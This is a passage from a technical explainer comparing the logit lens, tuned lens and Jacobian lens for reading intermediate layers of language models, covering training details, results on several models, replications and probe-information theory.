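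### A constant and a linear map

The logit lens sets all the later layers' updates to zero. Belrose and colleagues first replaced that zero with a trained constant vector, b_l, which can stand in for the average of those updates. They then added a trained matrix, A_l:

```
tuned lens at layer l = W_U · norm(A_l · h_l + b_l)
```

The matrix is there because vectors at different depths vary along different directions. In Pythia-12B, layer 4 introduces two coordinates with far more variance than the rest, and the pattern of variation among the others drifts with depth. A matrix can shrink outsized coordinates and move information into directions that W_U reads. In the earlier three-dimensional example, this matrix would do the later layer's work:

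```
1  0   2
0  1  −2
0  0   1
```

The tuned lens turns the early vector (2, 2, 1) into (4, 0, 1), so the reading for the correct letter rises from 50% to 98% without running the later layer.

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final probabilities, p, and the lens's probabilities, q:

```
KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens v of  p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )
```

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the lens assigns low probability to a token to which the model assigns high probability. An optimiser adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce the average divergence over many text positions, while the model and W_U stay fixed.

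Belrose and colleagues trained the lenses on text held back from each model's pretraining data, except for GPT-2 and BLOOM, which have no public held-back set. For those models they used the Pile, a large text collection. Each lens started as a copy of the logit lens and trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 66 million tokens. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. For the largest GPT-2, each lens's matrix has 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have 80 million, take considerably more steps to train, and often give worse predictions.

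The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, including its mistakes, whereas a probe for the correct option is trained on labels that the model may not be able to produce. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that the lens therefore cannot learn information beyond what the model has computed. This guards against adding outside answers, but it doesn't show that the model has computed the information by a particular layer. A lens at layer 5 is trained to predict the last layer's output, so its matrix may do some of the computation that the model does between those layers.

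The same work gave models sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. At early to middle layers, tuned-lens readings came closer to those probabilities than the final output did. The paper infers that the models had a near-optimal prediction, which later layers moved away from. The lens's training could also explain this result. If the final output is the true distribution plus errors that no linear map can predict from the earlier vector, the best-fitting lens will leave the errors out. Its reading would then be more accurate than the output it was trained to match, even if the model had not yet formed that prediction.

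### What the plain lens got wrong

The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias that Belrose and colleagues had measured in GPT-Neo-2.7B. They also found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranked the input token itself first. On a prompt that ends in "Answer: (", a lens with this fault would tend to return the bracket, whatever the layer encoded about the options.

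A tuned lens matrix can weaken the part of the vector that identifies the current token. It can also turn that part into a prediction of what usually comes next, such as "York" after "New". The second change improves the match with the final output but requires no information from earlier in the prompt.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens. The table gives the share of positions at which each lens ranked the correct next token first.

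| Reading taken after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The correction triples the score at layer 0 and adds 5 to 8 points at most later layers. Even with the correction, accuracy doubles between layer 6 and the last layer, so the logit lens's mismatch explains only part of the rise with depth. The rest reflects either further computation in later layers or information that early layers already encode but a linear correction cannot extract.

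### Option letters before the choice

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied tuned lenses to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions with a fixed set of answers. One task was MMLU, with the options A to D. The others were judging whether a text is positive or negative (SST), whether one sentence follows from another (NLI), and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). Every prompt began with four worked examples. At each layer, the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by the lens's scores and plotted the average rank of each option.

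The curves had two phases. The options usually rose from far down the vocabulary to the top few ranks within the first half of the layers. The second half determined which one ranked first. For Pythia-6.9B on MMLU, the leading letter kept changing, with some bias toward "A" in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

The paper describes the first phase as identifying the appropriate options, meaning the valid answer labels rather than the correct one. All four letters are valid on every MMLU question, and the worked examples show that a letter comes next. A model can therefore rank the letters A to D highest by recognising the format, before comparing the options.

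A letter's average rank also cannot show whether the lens ranks the correct letter first on individual questions. Suppose each letter is correct equally often and a lens always ranks the correct one first among the four. The letter "A" then has rank 1 on a quarter of the questions and an average rank of 3 on the others, for an overall average of 2.5. A lens that ordered the letters at random would also average 2.5. A more useful curve tracks the rank of the letter that the model eventually chooses on each question. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal plotted this with the plain logit lens. For Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, the eventual choice had an average rank of 2.42 among the four letters before layer 25 and 1.01 after it. The same curve under a tuned lens would show how much of that delay a linear correction removes.

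Activation patching supports the two phases without relying on any lens. The researchers took the vector at the position where the model produces its answer to a sentiment question and copied it into the same layer of an MMLU run. When they patched the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter from A to D. When they patched layers after a transition layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the transition was close to the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which met this ranking criterion later than the patching result would suggest because its tuned lens readings included "neutral", which was not an option, and sometimes a lower-case letter. The experiment is good evidence about when the kind of answer becomes fixed at that position, but it does not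 test when the model chooses among the four letters.

### Checks for training artefacts

The same paper reports that very common tokens dominate the earliest tuned-lens readings of ordinary text. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time, although these tokens made up only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of those early readings differed from the eventual output. The paper interprets them as guesses the model makes while it lacks context.

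Frequent tokens also have a large influence on the KL loss, so the researchers checked whether training had caused the pattern. They retrained a lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000. That token was still the second most common top reading in the early layers, which makes simple overtraining on it an unlikely explanation. They also found that the tuned lens's average probability for each token matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability. This check is weaker, because training pushes the constant towards matching those averages whatever the vector contains.

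Neither check shows that the guess comes from the model rather than the lens. According to the paper, the best strategy without information about the context is to predict common words. That is also the best strategy for a lens trained to predict the final output from a vector that contains little relevant information. The same problem affects the finding that determiners such as "the" become the top prediction around layer 5, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20. A lens that defaulted to common words would predict determiners at early layers even if those layers encoded nothing about the sentence.

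The option letters in the MMLU experiment are harder to explain this way. The experiment used lenses that Belrose and colleagues had trained on general text, where a lone "B" or "C" is rarely the next token. A constant learned from such text would not favour all four letters, so their rise must depend on the prompt.

### The constant in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares the tuned lens with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first 33% of the model's depth, the tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens did, yet the two lenses read each token along nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the tuned lens's constant term, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell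 almost to zero. The tuned lens's matrix therefore had almost no effect on the readings, and its advantage came from the constant, which does not depend on the prompt.

The constant b_l can dominate the reading if it is much longer than the vector the lens adds it to. Vectors for different prompts then point in almost the same direction after the addition, so the output step gives nearly the same probabilities for all of them. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's output does not depend on its input in these layers.

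From around layer 38, the tuned lens could show the model's answer but obscure the intermediate step. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before giving its colour, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments below layer 58, then showed both words in turn. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the tuned lens matched the final output best at every depth but was the least successful of the three lenses at recovering the intermediate concept. It recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

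Barez and colleagues describe the tuned lens as a tool for showing what a model is likely to predict, rather than what it is computing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens uses early signals about what kind of token is coming and outputs the most likely token of that kind. An early "red" might therefore be useful to a researcher who wants only the final answer, even though the vector at layer 38 may encode that the answer is a colour without encoding which colour. A similar question with the answer "blue" would help to show whether the vector encodes the specific colour. If the lens also gave "red" for that question, its first "red" would have been correct by chance.

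The result for the first third of the layers comes from one model and does not hold in the same form everywhere. In the 12-layer model above, the tuned lens was right 9.0% of the time at layer 0. "The" makes up only about 4% to 5% of tokens in the Wikipedia text used by *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, so a lens that always returned one common token would probably not reach 9%. The early readings from Lombardo and colleagues' trained correction also matched the model's output far more often than a fixed guess would. Those readings must vary with the input, although they may depend on little more than the current token.

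### A better match without the answer

An invented example shows how far a constant can improve the match. Suppose a model answers every four-option question correctly, giving the right letter a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. The four letters are correct equally often. At an early layer, the logit lens gives each letter 0.01% and the rest to unrelated tokens. A constant that raises all four letters to 25% has these effects, with ties broken at random:

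| Lens | KL divergence from the final output | Correct token ranks first in the whole vocabulary | Correct letter ranks first of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 13.0 bits | 0% | 25% |
| Logit lens plus constant | 1.8 bits | 25% | 25% |
| Exact match with the model | 0 bits | 100% | 100% |

The constant removes more than 11 of the 13 bits of KL divergence and raises full-vocabulary accuracy from 0% to 25%, but the lens still cannot distinguish a question with the answer "A" from one with the answer "C". Only the last 1.8 bits depend on which letter is correct. A lower KL divergence therefore does not prove that a lens has recovered information about the answer.

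One test is to remove the constant, as Gurnee and colleagues did, and see whether the tuned lens still differs from the logit lens. If it does not, the matrix has contributed nothing. This alone does not prove that the vector lacks the answer, because the constant can also cancel a fixed preference for one answer, as in Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-answer example. The constant contains no information about the question, but cancelling the preference allows a difference already present in the logits to change the ranking.

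A more direct test scores the lens on which questions it gets right, after correcting for any fixed preference among the options. *Overthinking the Truth* uses such a measure, called calibrated accuracy. With two labels, the lens's answer counts as correct if the right label's probability is higher than that label's median across the dataset. Raising a label's probability equally on all questions also raises its median, so it doesn't improve the score, and a lens that gives the same reading for every question cannot beat guessing.

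Belrose and colleagues used calibrated accuracy to test the tuned lens on BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens had been too unreliable. The task, SICK, asks which of three logical relations holds between two sentences, and the prompts contained examples with false labels. In all three models, accuracy peaked at roughly 40% to 45% at an early layer, then fell to about 33%, the level of guessing, at the last layer. The tuned lens therefore recovered some information about individual questions that no longer showed in the final output. The effect is small, and it is unclear how much of it the logit lens would have shown under the same scoring.

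Stronger evidence for the matrix comes from their attempt to detect prompts containing a malicious instruction to give a wrong answer. They gave a standard anomaly detector each lens's scores for the possible answers at every layer of Pythia-12B. On yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, the detector separated malicious from normal prompts perfectly with the tuned lens (a score of 1.00, where guessing gives 0.5) but only weakly with the logit lens (0.61). For two-answer tasks, they used the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, so a shift common to all prompts could not help the detector. But on SciQ, the logit lens did slightly better (0.70 against 0.64). Because the detector used all layers at once, these results do not show how early the useful information appears.

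The tuned lens has a less consistent advantage in other comparisons that depend on differences between prompts. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trained classifiers on lens readings from each layer to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Neither lens was consistently better across three Llama models. Readings from both lenses had some predictive power from very early layers, but they could reflect how hard a question looks rather than its answer.

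Even a good tuned lens captures only part of what the vector encodes. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object, then trained probes on the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" across the layers. These scores retained much of the information about the image, including details the question had not mentioned, but less than the full vectors did.

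A lens that decodes the answer at an earlier layer may also fail to identify a layer where changing the vector changes the answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens of web text. On geography prompts, at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the tuned lens ranked the correct token first 70% of the time, compared with 26% for the logit lens. The researchers then used each lens to choose the layer where adding a vector would most increase the probability of a target answer. The logit lens found the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens pointed to layer 21, where adding the vector had only 8% of the effect it had at layer 24, the best layer.

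## Correcting the mismatch with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how the later layers respond when an intermediate vector changes slightly, and uses the average response to turn the vector into words. The tuned lens instead learns which final outputs tend to follow the vector. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their tests on Claude models, it recovered unspoken steps of a computation more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which on a multiple-choice question is the answer.

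### From the later layers' response to a reading

A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Each entry gives the rate at which one output of a function changes when one of its inputs changes:

```
J[i, j] = ∂(output i) / ∂(input j)
```

In the earlier three-dimensional example, raising z by 1 changes the three entries of the later vector by 2, −2 and 1, which are the entries in the third column of the Jacobian. The full Jacobian is the same matrix that corrected the reading in the tuned-lens version. A tuned lens has to learn this matrix from the model's outputs, but we can compute the Jacobian directly from the later layer.

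Real layers are not linear, so the Jacobian differs from one prompt to the next, and Gurnee and colleagues average it. They ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. For each layer l, they computed how the vector at every position t affects the final vectors at that position and at all later ones, t':

```
J_l = average over prompts, t and t' ≥ t of  ∂h_final(t') / ∂h_l(t)

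J-lens at layer l = W_U · norm(J_l · h_l)
```

This gives one matrix per layer, which is used for every prompt. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. At a single position, the Jacobian is the identity plus the rate at which the later layers' updates change with h_l. The logit lens omits the second term.

No step in the J-lens method uses answers to questions or fits anything to the model's outputs. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens also has no constant term.

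The gradients take the most computation. Each prompt needs one backward pass for every entry of the vector, so 1,000 prompts would take about four million passes in a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries. Far fewer prompts may be enough, since in Claude Sonnet 4.5 a J-lens averaged over only ten prompts recovered unspoken steps better than the other two lenses.

### What the average keeps and what it loses

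*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, explains why a Jacobian can be more informative than a trained map. A map trained to predict the final layer captures everything that tends to accompany a concept, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian captures only which outputs would become more likely after a tiny increase along the concept's direction.

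Suppose two coordinates, p and q, are always equal in the training text, and the later layers use only p, giving some word a logit of 2p. A trained map fits this text perfectly with weights (2, 0), (0, 2) or (1, 1). The Jacobian is always (2, 0). On a new prompt with p = 0 and q = 1, the map with weights (1, 1) gives the word a logit of 1, but the model gives it 0.

The J-lens also includes effects on later positions, so it can detect words that the logit lens may miss. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where the next word is "plays". The J-lens can detect "basketball", which a reading of the next token would miss, as a word that the model may produce later.

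According to the review, most of the J-lens's measured advantage comes from covering later positions as well as the current one. Versions that covered only the current position did just slightly better than the logit lens in the recovery tests. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from detecting words the model might produce later, rather than from reading the next one more accurately. That part of the gain would help little at the answer position, where the next token is the answer. However, Gurnee and colleagues told the reviewer that even the restricted version looked better than the logit lens in earlier layers, an improvement their scores may not capture.

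Averaging can also erase a signal that the model uses on every prompt. Suppose that raising z by 1 increases the lead of "C" over "D" by 4 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 4 in the other half. The average effect is zero, so the J-lens shows no preference. This could happen with lettered options. If a vector encodes "the third option is right", later layers must convert it to "C" in one list and "D" in another, and in most ordinary text it has no effect on letters. The J-lens would therefore probably miss a position signal like the one Wong and colleagues' probes found after the last option. Follow-up work cited by Petrowitsch and colleagues also indicates that the J-lens favours directions whose effects stay consistent across positions and contexts.

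### Unspoken steps in Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues chose the intermediate concepts in their six sets of prompts so that each was a single token and appeared in neither the text nor the answer. They number depth from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the model.

On the earlier prompt with Mars as its unspoken step, the J-lens showed "color" soon after layer 38, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave only fragments below layer 58, but it showed "Mars" and "red" in much the same layers as the J-lens, which had no obvious lead on "red". The clearest gain from the J-lens was therefore "color", which describes the kind of answer needed. The J-lens showed "color" at depths where the tuned lens already ranked "red" first, which supports the suspicion that those layers encode the type of answer before the answer itself.

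Two other prompts gave similar results. When Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently, both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before. For a request in Chinese for the opposite of "small", both lenses showed "opposite" and then "big" or "large", but the J-lens showed "Chinese" one layer earlier than the logit lens did.

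To score the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as recovered at k if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. If a concept's best ranks on three prompts are 1, 3 and 40, the lens recovers one of the three at k = 1, two at k = 10 and all three at k = 100. They combined the results for different values of k into one score, which is 1 if the concept always ranks first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets of prompts. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and associations, and substantially on the multilingual, arithmetic, poetry and typo prompts.

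The score counts a success at any layer, so it does not measure how early a lens shows the concept. A lens that shows "Mars" at layer 40 scores the same as one that shows it at layer 80. The side-by-side readings are better evidence about depth, but they come from only six prompts.

In a longer calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The J-lens gave 21 the top rank at around layer 71, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching placed the steps at the same depths. The answer probably does form late here, since the model has to compute 42 before it can add 7.

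### Ablations and swaps

A word's J-lens vector is its row in the matrix W_U · J_l. If the model uses this direction to represent the word's concept, changing the activation at layer l along it should change any answer that depends on the concept.

Gurnee and colleagues first removed the component along the intermediate concept's J-lens vector. On the multi-step prompts, this changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, as measured by KL divergence. Part of that difference may not be specific to the concept, because later layers amplify J-lens directions far more strongly than random ones. A large change in the output therefore doesn't by itself show that the direction represents the right concept.

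Swapping two concepts is a more specific test. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider. The researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the vector:

```
h_new = h + V · (swap(c) − c)
```

The columns of V are the two J-lens vectors, and c holds the vector's two coordinates along them. If c is (3, 0), the swap makes it (0, 3) and leaves the component perpendicular to both J-lens vectors unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with the other two lenses' directions worked substantially less often.

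The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap could be changing the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers' vectors. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

One of their examples comes close to a lettered question. Sonnet 4.5 was given a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and was told that the last outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". It then had to repeat or switch its choice and reply with a single letter. At the full stop that ended the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" directions changed the reply from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the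 sad one. The choice was therefore present as a strategy before it became a letter, so comparing "A" with "B" could have missed it. This is a single pair of prompts, but the result matches the order found in the experiments on lettered options.

Ordinary multiple-choice questions may depend less on such words. In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on multi-step facts fell almost to zero, but the score on MMLU hardly changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, lists multiple-choice answering among the abilities that survive the removal. The researchers left in the directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens, which would usually include the option letters, so the experiment doesn't show that the model can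 answer without those letters' directions. But it suggests that success with unspoken steps may not carry over to MMLU questions.

### Where the J-lens is blank

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings, and no two of them agreed. Gurnee and colleagues found coherent J-lens readings between about layers 38 and 92, a range they interpret as a "global workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness. Barez and colleagues note that readings from earlier layers are noisy, while those from the last layers mostly repeat what the model is about to output.

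Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers lack such content or encode it in a form that the averaged Jacobian cannot translate. One experiment suggests that the model's representations change at about layer 38. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, the vector at that position varied smoothly with the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This measurement did not use the J-lens, so the change is not an artefact of the lens. But the experiment tested the identity of a word in the prompt, so it does not show whether earlier layers encode answers.

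Even within the readable range, the J-lens can miss information that the model is using. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. In one passage, no number appeared among the top J-lens tokens while the model continued the text, and replacing the forties with the sixties along J-lens directions did not move the line break. When the model had to state the line's length instead, number tokens appeared at twenty positions and it answered "46", which the same replacement changed to "65". Tests on eleven passages gave the same pattern. The model used the count in both tasks, but the J-lens showed it only when the model had to report it or calculate with it.

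Numbers were also the hardest concepts to swap. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one country for another in prompts about capitals, languages and similar facts, the expected answer came first in 42 of 48 trials. When they exchanged number words, it came first in 0 of 48. They suggest that the model either handles small numbers outside the directions the J-lens identifies, or represents them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number tokens. The second explanation is similar to the misalignment found for counts in Qwen3-8B, so the J-lens may not solve the logit lens's problem with counting.

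### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an independent test on two small GPT-2 models, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer tested. The test used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the token the model predicted next. In the 124-million-parameter model, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank for the token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In the 355-million-parameter model, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically tied at the other.

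The implementation appears to be sound. Setting J_l to the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the computed gradients matched direct measurements on the network. The first J-lens used only 30 text sequences, but a version with 150 also did worse than the logit lens at every layer. Since ten sequences were enough in Sonnet 4.5, the small sample is probably not the main cause of the poor results. The choice of positions mattered more. Excluding the first 32 tokens of each sequence from the average improved the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which was still much worse than the logit lens's rank.

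The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there was less mismatch to correct than in BLOOM or GPT-Neo.

The choice of measure explains more. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's next token worst of the three lenses, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as an advantage, because the J-lens is meant to show the computation rather than predict its result. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study how models recognise danger, also warns against reading its probabilities as a prediction of the next token. On next-token prediction, the GPT-2 result largely agrees with the original one, but it does not test whether the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts.

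A second measure gives stronger evidence that the J-lens works poorly in GPT-2, at least for predicting particular words. It scored predictions of the tokens one to five places later in the text, which should suit a lens that averages over future positions. In the smaller model, at layer 9, the J-lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats, a factor of several thousand in probability. In the larger model, the gap was 5 nats for the nearest token and about 7 for the others.

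One attempted repair, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, gave the J-lens the better rank at 7 of 11 layers, but the ranks were misleading. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. The trimmed lens had improved its ranks by favouring common tokens, much as a tuned lens can through its constant.

The next-token results matter more to a researcher studying when a model's answer emerges than the defence of the J-lens suggests, because the answer letter is the next token at the answer position. Ranking only the option letters might still favour the J-lens by removing competition from unrelated words, but none of these experiments did this.

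### Other replications

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* repeats the recovery and swap tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, in work done with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. It averages the Jacobian over 25 sequences and uses new prompts written to suit the model's abilities. An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, gives recovery scores for the original prompts over layers 1 to 23 of another model. The table compares these results with those for Sonnet 4.5.

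| Prompts | J-lens's lead over logit lens, Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens and logit lens scores, *The Jacobian lens* | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Substantial | 0.48 and 0.27 | Replicated |
| Typos | Substantial | 0.78 and 0.43 | Replicated |
| Associations | Modest | 0.05 and 0.00 | Low scores, judged a success |
| Multi-step facts | Modest | 0.53 and 0.26 | Ambiguous |
| Arithmetic | Substantial | 0.64 and 0.24 | Not replicated |
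| Poetry | Substantial | 0.04 and 0.03 | Not replicated |

Only one word counted as correct on the association prompts for Qwen, and the reviewer found that related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. For multi-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The timing test in Claude had been evidence against this pattern. The reviewer suspects that the facts were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris are linearly related, so the model may not have needed two separate steps. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could be due to mistakes in the experiment or the weaker model.

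Together, these results make it likely that the J-lens recovers some unspoken concepts in models other than Claude. They are less consistent than the original results, and they don't measure how many layers earlier the J-lens recovers these concepts than the logit lens does.

### Objects in images

The earliest J-lens readings come from a language model that was given images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an existing image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. They trained only an adapter of about 50 million parameters, which turns each image patch into a vector that enters the language model as if it were a word. At each layer, they checked whether a patch's vector scored higher for "dog" or for "grass".

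The logit lens began to read the dog patches as "dog" only in the middle layers. The J-lens did so from layer 12 of 78, while still reading the grass patches as "grass". A general preference for one word could distort this comparison, so Lee and colleagues also compared "dog" with "cat" on six images of each animal. They subtracted the share of cat patches read as "dog" from the share of dog patches read as "dog". By this measure, the J-lens distinguished the animals starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it often read the cats as dogs, an example of the constant preference for one option described earlier.

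The logit lens had such difficulty because the adapter's image vectors did not resemble the language model's word vectors. The average cosine similarity between an image vector and its closest word vector was 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. The image vectors still carried information about the picture. A linear probe on the adapter's output separated object patches from background with a score of 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5, and the language model's layers raised that score by at most 0.03. This only partly supports the J-lens result, because the probe did not have to tell dogs from cats.

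Lee and colleagues also tested whether GLM-5.2 uses these directions. Adding the J-lens direction for "cat" to the dog patches raised the logit of "cat" above that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Adding random directions, the row for "cat" in W_U or the average difference between cat and dog images instead changed at most one answer in 24 in each case. After the J-lens edit, the model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 trials, so the edit changed the animal without destroying the rest of the image.

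These readings do not contradict the noise that Gurnee and colleagues found in the first third of Claude. Lee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over 23 images instead of ordinary text, and compared two chosen words rather than ranking the whole vocabulary. The task was also easier for GLM-5.2's early layers, which only had to preserve the object's identity because the image encoder had already processed the picture. Reading "dog" from an image patch showing a dog is more like recognising a word in the prompt than working out the answer to a question.

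The same tests failed on smaller models. In Qwen3 8B and 14B, the J-lens distinguished dogs from cats only weakly and became worse with depth. In Qwen3 4B, it worked only in the last layers, and in all three models the logit lens worked better in late layers. Adding J-lens directions changed at most 1 of 12 answers. Lee and colleagues do not attribute this to size alone, because the Qwen models also differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training. All three Qwen models named the animals in the test images correctly, so the weak J-lens readings cannot mean that the information was missing.

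## Whether the probe overestimates what a layer encodes

When a probe finds the answer several layers before the logit lens does, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. Researchers train probes on hundreds or thousands of labelled questions, which is enough for a probe to learn patterns that help predict the answers. If a layer's vector records only the words of a question and its options, a probe might learn which words tend to go with right answers. It could then score above chance at a layer where the model has not yet compared the options, and the logit lens would be correct in showing no answer there.

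### The case for the logit lens

*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) argues that high probe accuracy is often too easy to achieve, especially when the task is simple and the vectors have many dimensions. It therefore treats a high lens score as more informative than high probe accuracy, as does *Overthinking the Truth*.

Kongmanee concedes that the answer may be decodable from a layer even when its lens score is low, and adds that middle layers may do work other than predicting the next token.

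Kongmanee also points to experiments in which changing internal representations controlled a network's output. But probes share this advantage with the lens, since Wong and Park and their colleagues changed models' answers by moving internal representations along directions that probes had found.

The concession affects how to read Kongmanee's results. In a test where one of several documents contained the answer, Kongmanee recorded the layer at which the lens first ranked the right token top and the layer from which it stayed top. These layers were furthest apart when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. Kongmanee interprets the distance as the amount of refinement the model needs. But if the lens misses earlier forms of the answer, refinement may begin before the first of these layers, and the distance would then cover only the last part of it.

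### What "information" means here

The prompt determines the answer, so an unlimited decoder could find it in the word vectors that enter the first layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues prove a related result for BERT, an early transformer, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors, and show that the vectors then contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence does.

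Even the single vector at the answer position may be enough for an unlimited decoder to recover the prompt and solve the question itself. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) concludes that different prompts never produce the same hidden state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the states determine the input, but computing it is difficult. The exception is the vector at that position before any attention, which is the same for every prompt that ends in the same bracket.

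Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy, and recommend the most accurate probe available. That works for measuring total information, but it wouldn't help find the layer at which an answer forms, because an ideal probe would succeed at almost every layer. They accept that simple probes may show how easily later computation could use the information, and they call for a rigorous measure of that ease.

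Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They first fix a family V of permitted decoders, then ask how much the best member of the family gains from seeing the vector:

```
usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log2 f(y | x) over all decoders f in V
```

Here X is the vector, Y is the answer, and f(y | x) is the probability that a decoder assigns to the right answer. H_V(Y) is the equivalent of H_V(Y | X) for decoders that ignore the vector. With four equally likely options, H_V(Y) is 2 bits. If the best linear decoder assigns the right option a probability of 50% on every question, H_V(Y | X) is 1 bit, so the layer has 1 bit of usable information for linear decoders.

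Computation can increase usable information, although it can never increase ordinary information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. A model's layers can also make information usable. In the earlier example, the answer depended on whether two coordinates had the same sign. If a layer multiplied the coordinates and stored the product, a linear probe could identify every answer.

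The probe therefore measures the information usable by the family of all linear decoders, while the lens measures the information usable by a family that contains only the lens and fixed guesses. R², the score in the counting experiments, also fits this scheme, because for linear regressions with errors of a fixed size, usable information is R² times the variance of the label. Saying that a layer "encodes the answer" is ambiguous unless the family is specified.

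### 2,128 questions and 3,072 dimensions

Restricting the decoder to linear probes does not prevent memorisation. Wong and colleagues trained on 90% of 2,365 questions, or about 2,128. The vectors in Llama-3.2-3B have 3,072 entries, so a linear classifier has 3,073 adjustable numbers for each answer letter, including the constant. To fit the training labels for one letter exactly, it has to solve

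```
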